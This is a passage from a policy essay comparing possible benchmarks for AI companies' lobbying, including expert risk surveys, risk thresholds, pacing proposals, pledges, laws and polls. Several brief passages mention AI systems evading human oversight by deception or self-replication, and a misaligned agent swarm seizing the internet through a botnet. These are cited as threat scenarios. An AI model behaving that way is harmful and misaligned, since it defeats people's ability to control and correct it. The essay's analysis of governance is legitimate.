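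Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. The difference is partly one of timing, because their report covers evidence published before December 2025, but the two documents also define loss of control differently. The February report defines it as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN brief defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is an easier condition to meet. Bengio's name is on both documents. In October 2026, a lobbyist playing down the danger could quote the February report, and a critic could quote the UN brief.

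| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | World Meteorological Organization and UN Environment Programme, 1988 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Climate change, its effects and responses to it | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Control of the text | Governments approve it in plenary | Independent writers have full discretion | Panel members have full discretion |
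| Treatment of policy | Assesses options and pathways against temperature limits | Describes risk management; makes no specific recommendations | Surveys governance instruments; finds little evidence on how well they work |

The literature behind these assessments differs greatly in depth. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions cites more than 18,000 scientific papers. The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites more than 380 sources, including preprints and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The comparison is harsh, because the panel's report appeared less than five months after its members took office. But a longer reference list would not solve the main problem. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. It plans a brief on the subject,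 which could be more useful for judging lobbying than anything it has published so far.

The panel's closest thing to a policy benchmark so far is its view that a balanced approach would combine binding law with softer tools such as standards and voluntary commitments. A critic could cite this view against a company that rejects all binding rules, but not against one that opposes a particular audit bill.

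Researchers have also tried to agree on what they still need to find out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out an international research agenda that includes system evaluations, loss-of-control risk assessment and secure infrastructure for testing. Some of this agreement is about the need to develop methods that auditors would already need under an audit law. A company could accept the whole agenda and argue that it shows such a law would be premature. A critic could reply that developers will have little reason to pay for better methods until a law requires them.

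### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers on this question. It was run by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues responded, about 15 percent of those invited. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more.

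The estimates varied with the wording of the question, which is a reason to be careful with them. One group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10 percent for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Many respondents probably did not have a settled estimate.

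The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, gave people more time to think. Its *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and most of the others were specialists in particular risks. They made individual forecasts, debated in teams and had incentives to write persuasive arguments. After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed about the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, which the median AI specialist put at 3 percent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent.

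For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute then brought together a smaller group of 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent weeks looking for the causes of their disagreement. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 percent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 percent. These figures show that the disagreement persisted through weeks of discussion, but they don't indicate how common each view is among experts, because the institute chose participants for their opposing views.

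Regulation does not have to wait until these groups agree. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, applied to a population of 8 billion, comes to about 30 million expected deaths. Someone who accepted that figure could consistently support strict rules, though none of these surveys covered which rules would lower the risk.

Expert forecasts can also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave AI models an even chance of reaching 75 percent by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier. A benchmark for lobbying that relied on these experts' median forecasts would need frequent revision, although this does not mean that they also underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

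### What do they think developers should do?

Experts seem to agree much more about good practice. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts about 50 practices that developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) might adopt. On average, 98 percent of respondents agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission third-party audits, restrict unsafe uses and have people attack their models to find weaknesses.

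That survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its sample was small, with 51 replies from the 92 people Schuett and colleagues invited from AGI developers, universities and civil society. They chose people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, so they were unlikely to invite researchers who thought AGI was a distraction. The result shows that people already working on the problem, including people at the companies, shared a view of good practice in 2023, but not that AI researchers in general did.

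Other evidence suggests that many AI researchers share the general concern without knowing the arguments in detail. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals might all seek power or resources to achieve them. This idea is central to many arguments about loss of control.

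A company that opposes audits of any kind would have had little support among the experts in Schuett's sample. But the survey asked about good practice, not legal duties. A respondent who favoured audits might still worry that a statute would lock in today's testing methods, or that there were too few competent auditors.

### Which laws do they want?

General support for regulation is easy to find. The Pew Research Center, in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), surveyed 1,013 US-based experts identified through AI conferences. Only a modest majority, 56 percent, worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, and the question did not concern any particular law.

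Prominent AI researchers took opposite sides on SB 1047, a detailed AI bill that California's legislature considered in 2024. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, together with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, wrote to state leaders in support of the bill and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that it would punish developers, hold back open-source work and harm academic research. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful applications instead of the underlying technology. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill.

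Some of this split was about risk. LeCun had long dismissed fears of AI causing human extinction, so he had little reason to want a law designed around catastrophe. Li's argument is more important for accusations that companies say one thing and do another, because much of it would hold even if the danger were serious. When Google asked for amendments, it could point to respected scientists who did not want the bill either.

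Knowing which experts took each side does little to show who was right about the bill, and the experts' interests don't show it either. LeCun worked for a company that opposed the bill, and Li had co-founded an AI start-up. Bengio and Hinton had become public campaigners on AI risk, which gave them reputations to protect. These interests are reasons to check each argument carefully.

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, and others for advice on a new approach. She co-led the state expert group whose report informed the bill's successor, California's disclosure law SB 53. Researchers seem to find it easier to support laws that require developers to disclose what they are doing than laws that make them liable for it or set rules for how they build.

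### How much evidence should a law wait for?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. Companies can cite the first risk to oppose a bill or the second to support it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to making regulation wait for a high standard of proof. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argue that the available evidence is skewed, because companies decide what to disclose about their own systems and researchers can more easily document harms that have already happened, or that are simple to count, than unprecedented ones. Requiring lawmakers to wait for proof therefore favours some conclusions before anyone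 has looked at the facts.

The tobacco comparison is a useful warning, though it is easier to apply in hindsight. By the 1960s, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the industry was disputing that evidence. For some catastrophic AI risks, much of the evidence people want does not exist yet. A legislator who asks for it may be stalling, or may want to know whether a costly rule would work.

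In the *Science* article *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), including Li, put more weight on evidence as the foundation for policy. Instead of telling governments to wait for more evidence, they want policy to help produce it faster, for instance by encouraging testing before release, requiring more transparency from developers and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

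Casper and colleagues take a similar position. They propose 15 goals for regulation, including developer registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The two groups disagree about how dangerous it is to demand evidence before regulating, but both want laws that would produce more evidence. Casper and Bommasani were also both in the writing group for the 2026 safety report.

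This overlap is probably the best expert basis for judging AI lobbying at present. A company that says the science is too uncertain for strict limits, and then lobbies against incident reporting, is resisting one way to reduce the uncertainty. It may still have a fair complaint about a 72-hour deadline or about publishing details that would help attackers. Neither paper sets a reporting deadline.

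### Harms that are already here

Some researchers think this discussion starts from the wrong risks. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected actual ones. They named the exploitation of workers, large-scale data theft, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that requires transparency and accountability from the companies building these systems. Li similarly thought SB 1047 did too little about problems such as bias and deepfakes.

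The two scientific bodies also differ in which risks they emphasize. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 International AI Safety Report to emerging risks, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers catastrophic risks too, but gives more attention to human rights, children's safety and unequal access. It reports, for example, that AI-generated child sexual abuse material now circulates more often online.

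Rules against such material don't have to compete with rules on catastrophic risk, and a disclosure law could help with both. But legislators' time is limited, and a company may support a deepfake bill while opposing audits of frontier models. Someone who puts present harms first could rate the company well, while someone who follows Hinton's view of the risk could rate it badly, and each could cite a scientific report.

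## Does AI safety have an agreed goal like the Paris temperature limit?

AI safety has no agreed goal like the Paris temperature limit. The Paris goal gives critics of climate lobbying a limit on one quantity that scientists can measure, and nearly every government backs it. Governments, researchers, campaigners and AI companies have all proposed ways to limit the danger from AI, but they disagree about what to measure, and most have not specified a number.

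### The Seoul pledge

Governments came closest to an agreed goal in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which followed the one at Bletchley Park. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union planned to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks: giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. The United States signed the statement. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining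 severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no agreed thresholds. Its closing statement was mainly about open, inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both backed the Seoul plan, declined to sign it. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 focused on access to AI and its uses in development, and also produced no thresholds. Developers had separately committed at Seoul to set their own thresholds, so the companies were left to define the limits.

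Even if the ministers had kept to their timetable, the result would have been weaker than a temperature limit. They wanted to find the point at which a model would be dangerous *without* safeguards, and they did not promise to stop anyone from building or releasing models beyond it. A critic can use the Seoul text against a company that denies AI could pose severe risks, but it is little help in judging a company's position on a particular bill.

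### A limit on the probability of disaster

Several dangerous industries use risk thresholds, which are stated levels of risk above which an activity is unacceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that AI regulation could use them too. They define a threshold as a likelihood paired with a severity. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would have one such failure in about 100 years.

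In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those thresholds, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. So even where regulators have agreed on numbers, a company can reasonably argue, across a hundredfold range of risk, that a safety measure costs too much.

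Regulators can estimate such probabilities from historical data, models or expert judgement. Aviation has a long record of flights and failures, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. A developer would have to rely on a risk model, which traces the steps from a system's capabilities to the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a competent group attempting a biological attack in a given year is 1 in 10. The chance that an AI model supplies the knowledge the group lacks is also 1 in 10, and the chance that the attack then kills thousands of people is 1 in 100. The yearly risk by this route is:

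1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000

An analyst who thinks the model would supply the missing knowledge half the time gets 1 in 2,000, and there are no past attacks of this kind to show who is right. A full estimate would also have to cover every other route to disaster, which Koessler and colleagues consider particularly hard for a general-purpose technology. They call risk thresholds "ideal, though immature", but think they can help set capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before its developer needs extra safety measures. In 2024, they noted that companies setting these thresholds mostly considered whether a model *could* cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely it was to do so. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute was still advising Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

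Even if governments agreed on a numerical limit, experts could disagree about whether the world was within it. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and AI specialists put it at 3 percent. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year for the superforecasters and 1 in 2,600 for the specialists. The real risk is unlikely to be so even, but the conversion allows a comparison with annual limits like those used in nuclear safety. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the superforecasters would conclude that the world was within the limit, and the specialists that it was well over.

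A stricter limit would remove that disagreement. The British figure of 1 in 10,000 applies to the death of one member of the public, and most people would presumably want a much lower limit for the death of everyone. With a limit of 1 in a million, both groups would consider the risk too high, by a factor of about 50 on one estimate and 390 on the other. They could then agree that something had to change, even if they disagreed about what to change.

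### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Some campaigners avoid probabilities by naming things that must never happen. In September 2025, Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Their examples of possible prohibitions included giving AI systems control of nuclear weapons and building systems that replicate without human approval.

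A red line is a good benchmark for a bill that would ban the same thing. If a company lobbied against a ban on AI control of nuclear launches, a critic could object without a risk model. But the disputed American frontier AI laws mostly require disclosure, incident reports or audits. These requirements may make a developer less likely to cross a red line, but a critic would again have to estimate by how much.

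Whether someone has crossed a line can also depend on how narrowly the line is worded. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Journalists later pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic's line concerns who makes the decision, so a strike that kills many civilians does not necessarily violate it.

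The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is more ambitious. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

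This is a clearer goal than the Seoul ministers set, and it includes conditions for lifting the ban. A regulator would still need to tell in advance whether a planned system would be superintelligent, and someone would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus. The Statement also doesn't specify what kind of law should follow. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A company could endorse the Statement but oppose the bill because the bill includes no conditions for lifting the ban.

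### Calls to slow down

In 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In the quoted wording, the employees ask for the means to control the pace but do not propose a pace. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above "a specified capability level", but someone still has to specify that level.

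The letter's concern is that AI will increasingly do the research that produces better AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much this automation would speed up capability growth. That uncertainty affects how soon anyone would need a limit and how strict it should be.

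By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute observed that each company made its support conditional on rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. The companies had not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Without these terms, an outsider cannot determine whether a company has broken its word, because the company can always claim that it is too early to pause.

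In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so safety work can keep up. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asked companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", but he gave no unit for that rate in his summary of the plan.

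Amodei's more specific sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance later frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators would also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The agency would set these thresholds, and Amodei proposed no values for them.

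An inspector could check a 90-day wait fairly easily, but this would only measure delay, and 90 days might be ample for one model and useless for another. The judging is also a weak point, since much would depend on risk assessments that companies write about their own models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of these assessments but asks who would decide whether the assessments were good enough, and doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming them.

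Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Anthropic itself judges when the delay should end.

### Perplexity as a thermometer

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to a temperature reading. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of N tokens,

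log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. On a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If these are natural logarithms, the probability given to the correct token rose from about 40 to 47 percent, taking a geometric average. OpenAI associates the later score with models that consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

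Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for a limit. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's own warning that scores are hard to compare because developers use different data, and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and reasoning. A limit set in 2023 just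 below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

The same post quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Climate scientists can estimate how 2°C of warming would affect crops and coastlines, but developers who agreed to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 would not know what they were giving up or which dangers they had already created.

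### Why no single quantity has emerged

Measures of AI risk become harder to use as they get closer to the harm itself. Anyone with access to a developer's records can count the computing operations used to train a model, and the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ of them poses systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, suitable for choosing which models to examine but not for deciding which may go ahead. Tests of a model's capabilities are more informative, but the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. The probability of catastrophe reflects all of these factors, but nobody can observe it.

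AI also lacks a common unit for its different dangers. Climate scientists can convert methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide by comparing how much each warms the planet. There is no accepted way to convert a model's skill at cyberattacks into an equivalent tendency to escape human control. Expected deaths could serve as a common unit, but estimating them depends on the same uncertain probabilities.

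Governments could still agree on an imperfect capability test first and work out the details later, as they did with the 1.5°C aim. There is no limit partly because measurement is difficult, but also because the governments that matter most have not wanted one. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

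Companies can also benefit from postponing the limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's policy framework of June 2026 specified federal preemption in far more detail than threshold definitions, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress adopted preemption first, it could override state laws before a federal limit existed.

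### From an agreed goal to a bill

Suppose all these obstacles disappeared, and three parties agreed that the risk of an AI catastrophe should not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year and that the present risk is 1 in 1,000 (both numbers are invented). A legislature is considering a bill that would require outside audits of frontier models. The first party expects audits to catch dangerous flaws, the second expects companies to pass the audits without changing anything, and the third expects some development to move to countries with weaker rules.

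| Party | Expected change in risk | Yearly risk with the bill | Position on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 percent lower | 1 in 1,250 | Supports it as a step towards the limit |
| Second | None | 1 in 1,000 | Sees no safety benefit to justify the cost |
| Third | 5 percent higher | About 1 in 950 | Opposes it as dangerous |

All three parties are sincere, and each one's position follows from the shared goal and its own forecast. The goal requires a 90 percent cut in risk, so even the first party thinks the bill falls far short. If each new law cut the remaining risk by 20 percent, it would take 11 such laws to get below the limit. The first party might therefore oppose the bill after all if it feared that legislators would pass it and then consider the problem solved.

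Experience would do little to settle the argument. Over ten years with the bill in force, the chance of no catastrophe would be 99.20 percent on the first party's forecast, 99.00 percent on the second's and 98.95 percent on the third's. These figures are so close that each party could take a decade without a catastrophe as confirmation.

An analyst can estimate a law's effect on emissions much better than its effect on AI safety. If a law closes a coal plant that emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and gas plants that emit 2 million tonnes replace its output, emissions fall by 3 million tonnes a year. Analysts can later check that estimate against fuel records. If a utility claims the law will have no effect on emissions, others can check that claim within a few years.

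The contrast with climate policy has limits. Climate analysts also have to estimate what would have happened without a law, and they face a version of the third party's worry, because factories can move to countries with weaker climate rules and emit as much there. The effect of funding research into new batteries is also difficult to express in tonnes of emissions. AI policy, meanwhile, has some measurable results. Regulators can count incidents, near misses and flaws that auditors find, and if a bill led auditors to find many serious flaws, the second party would have a reason to reconsider.

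InfluenceMap does not calculate the tonnes of emissions saved by every bill it uses as a benchmark either. For much of its scoring, it needs only the direction of a bill's effect on emissions, which it can take from the IPCC. The three parties in the example share a goal and a starting point but still disagree about the direction of the effect.

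## Could laws, pledges or public opinion serve as the benchmark?

Without an agreed limit on risk, critics who want an outside benchmark have to borrow one. The candidates are the laws that governments have passed or proposed, the pledges that companies have signed, and public opinion. To do the job well, a candidate should pass five tests:

- Independence: the companies under judgement did not write the standard and cannot easily rewrite it.
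- Acceptance: people who disagree about AI can both live with it. A standard that only safety campaigners respect will persuade only safety campaigners.
- Detail: an analyst can tell whether an amendment to a bill moves towards the standard or away from it.
- Coverage: the standard applies to every company, including those that have promised nothing.
- Stability: it lasts long enough for a company to know in advance how critics will judge it.

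Few standards pass all five tests. Adding detail usually makes a standard less widely accepted, because each new clause gives someone a reason to object. It also makes the standard less stable, because details go out of date. The Paris Agreement is vague enough that nearly every government has accepted it, and InfluenceMap gets the missing detail from the IPCC and national policy.

### Laws and official proposals

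If a carmaker objects to a government's emissions standard, InfluenceMap can cite the Paris commitment behind that standard. AI safety has no comparable treaty, so anyone scoring AI companies' lobbying has to choose which governments' policies to use as the benchmark.

A company's score can reverse depending on whether the benchmark is state or federal policy. In early 2026, Utah's legislature considered HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, whose Republican leader had received a letter from the White House. In the letter, the administration said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*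 (2026). A company that lobbied against HB 286 was therefore opposing a state safety bill while supporting federal policy.

InfluenceMap can drop a government that has left the Paris Agreement from its benchmarks. Someone scoring AI lobbying could drop the White House because it opposes frontier safety laws, but that would assume that a responsible government supports such laws, which is what the scorer needs the benchmark to establish.

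State laws are a better candidate than federal executive policy. They are detailed, and they bind every developer above their thresholds, whether or not it has promised anything. They also have some support in both parties. Republican-run Texas, for example, prohibits developing AI that encourages people to kill themselves, according to AP. In June 2026, 203 of the country's more than 7,000 state legislators, from 42 states, signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. But that is a small share, and a legislator can defend states' right to legislate without supporting any particular law.

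State laws also change, sometimes while companies are fighting them. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports. A company that opposed those requirements was at odds with Colorado law in April but not in June, even though its position hadn't changed.

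InfluenceMap handles this kind of change by scoring companies against a policy's original ambition. That rule can backfire with AI bills. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Seven weeks later, after comments from outside groups, they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, called the new version "meaningfully better" in a statement included in *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office. The original-ambition rule would use the earlier draft, which he liked less, as the benchmark.

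The June draft would have had licensed auditors examine large developers every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill replaces this with a yearly compliance audit but adds continuous assessment of the very largest developers by independent verifiers. A scorer comparing the two would have to decide which arrangement is more ambitious, a judgment that InfluenceMap's policy neutrality is supposed to make unnecessary.

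The July bill also contains something close to an official safety standard. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would apply this test to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. If Congress enacted the bill, critics would have a statutory standard to cite. But anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept a great deal of risk under that standard, because the anticipated benefits would be so large.

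The European Union's AI Act avoids the American dispute over who should legislate, and it binds American developers that offer their models in Europe. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring. A company that asked for this delay early on was opposing the law, while the same request would now match official policy. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, were not part of the postponement, so they are a steadier benchmark. Even so, a company advising Congress can reasonably say that Congress is free to choose differently from Europe.

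### Pledges

Companies cannot easily complain about a standard they have signed. They have signed several since 2023, though not every company signed each one.

| Pledge | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
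| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Safety and security chapter only | Yes | Yes |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The Biden administration arranged commitments in 2023 in which companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, protect them against theft, and report publicly on their capabilities and limits. The signers intended to keep these promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. They therefore expected regulation of some kind, but a company that opposes a given bill can say it expected different rules.

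The Seoul commitments go furthest. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks and define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Coverage is unusually broad, with Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates among the original 16 signers. But each company sets its own thresholds, which makes the commitments less independent as a benchmark.

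The EU Code of Practice is more independent. Outside experts drafted it, with Yoshua Bengio among the chairs, and the companies were just some of the many parties that commented. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A company can escape most pledges as a benchmark by refusing to sign them. The Code is a partial exception because it describes an accepted way to comply with a law that binds Meta anyway, so a scorer has some justification for applying it to Meta.

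President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. One of the six companies was Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court.

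Each signer agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

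None of the four layers involves publishing anything or telling a government about an incident. The 2023 commitments did include public reporting, so two administrations have obtained different promises from many of the same companies within about three years. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which leaves them to supply the missing detail.

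The Accord commits its signers to almost nothing on legislation. They agree that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could sign the Accord and lobby against an audit bill a month later without breaking that commitment, by arguing that it was too early to legislate.

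Critics can still fairly measure a company by a pledge it helped to write, provided they treat a bad result as more informative than a good one. The Accord's signers called its controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". If one of them then told Congress that outside assessment of frontier models was a waste of money, critics could fairly ask it to explain the contradiction. If it endorsed a bill that copied the Accord, it would show only that it accepts terms it had already agreed to. Critics can't remove the companies' influence by going back to an earlier version, as InfluenceMap does with policies, if the pledge was a bargain with the companies from the start.

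### Public opinion

Polls do well on independence and coverage, since companies don't control the answers and the public's wishes apply to every company. Americans also give fairly consistent answers to general questions about AI.

| Poll | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, reported October 2026 | AI is developing "too fast" | 64 percent; 27 percent chose "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" |
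| AP-NORC, reported October 2026 | "Extremely" or "very" important that the government ensures AI stays under human control | About 80 percent |
| Fox News, May 2026 | "Extremely" or "very" urgent for the government to address AI regulation | 77 percent |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public should take priority over promoting innovation | 80 percent to 19 percent |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65 percent |

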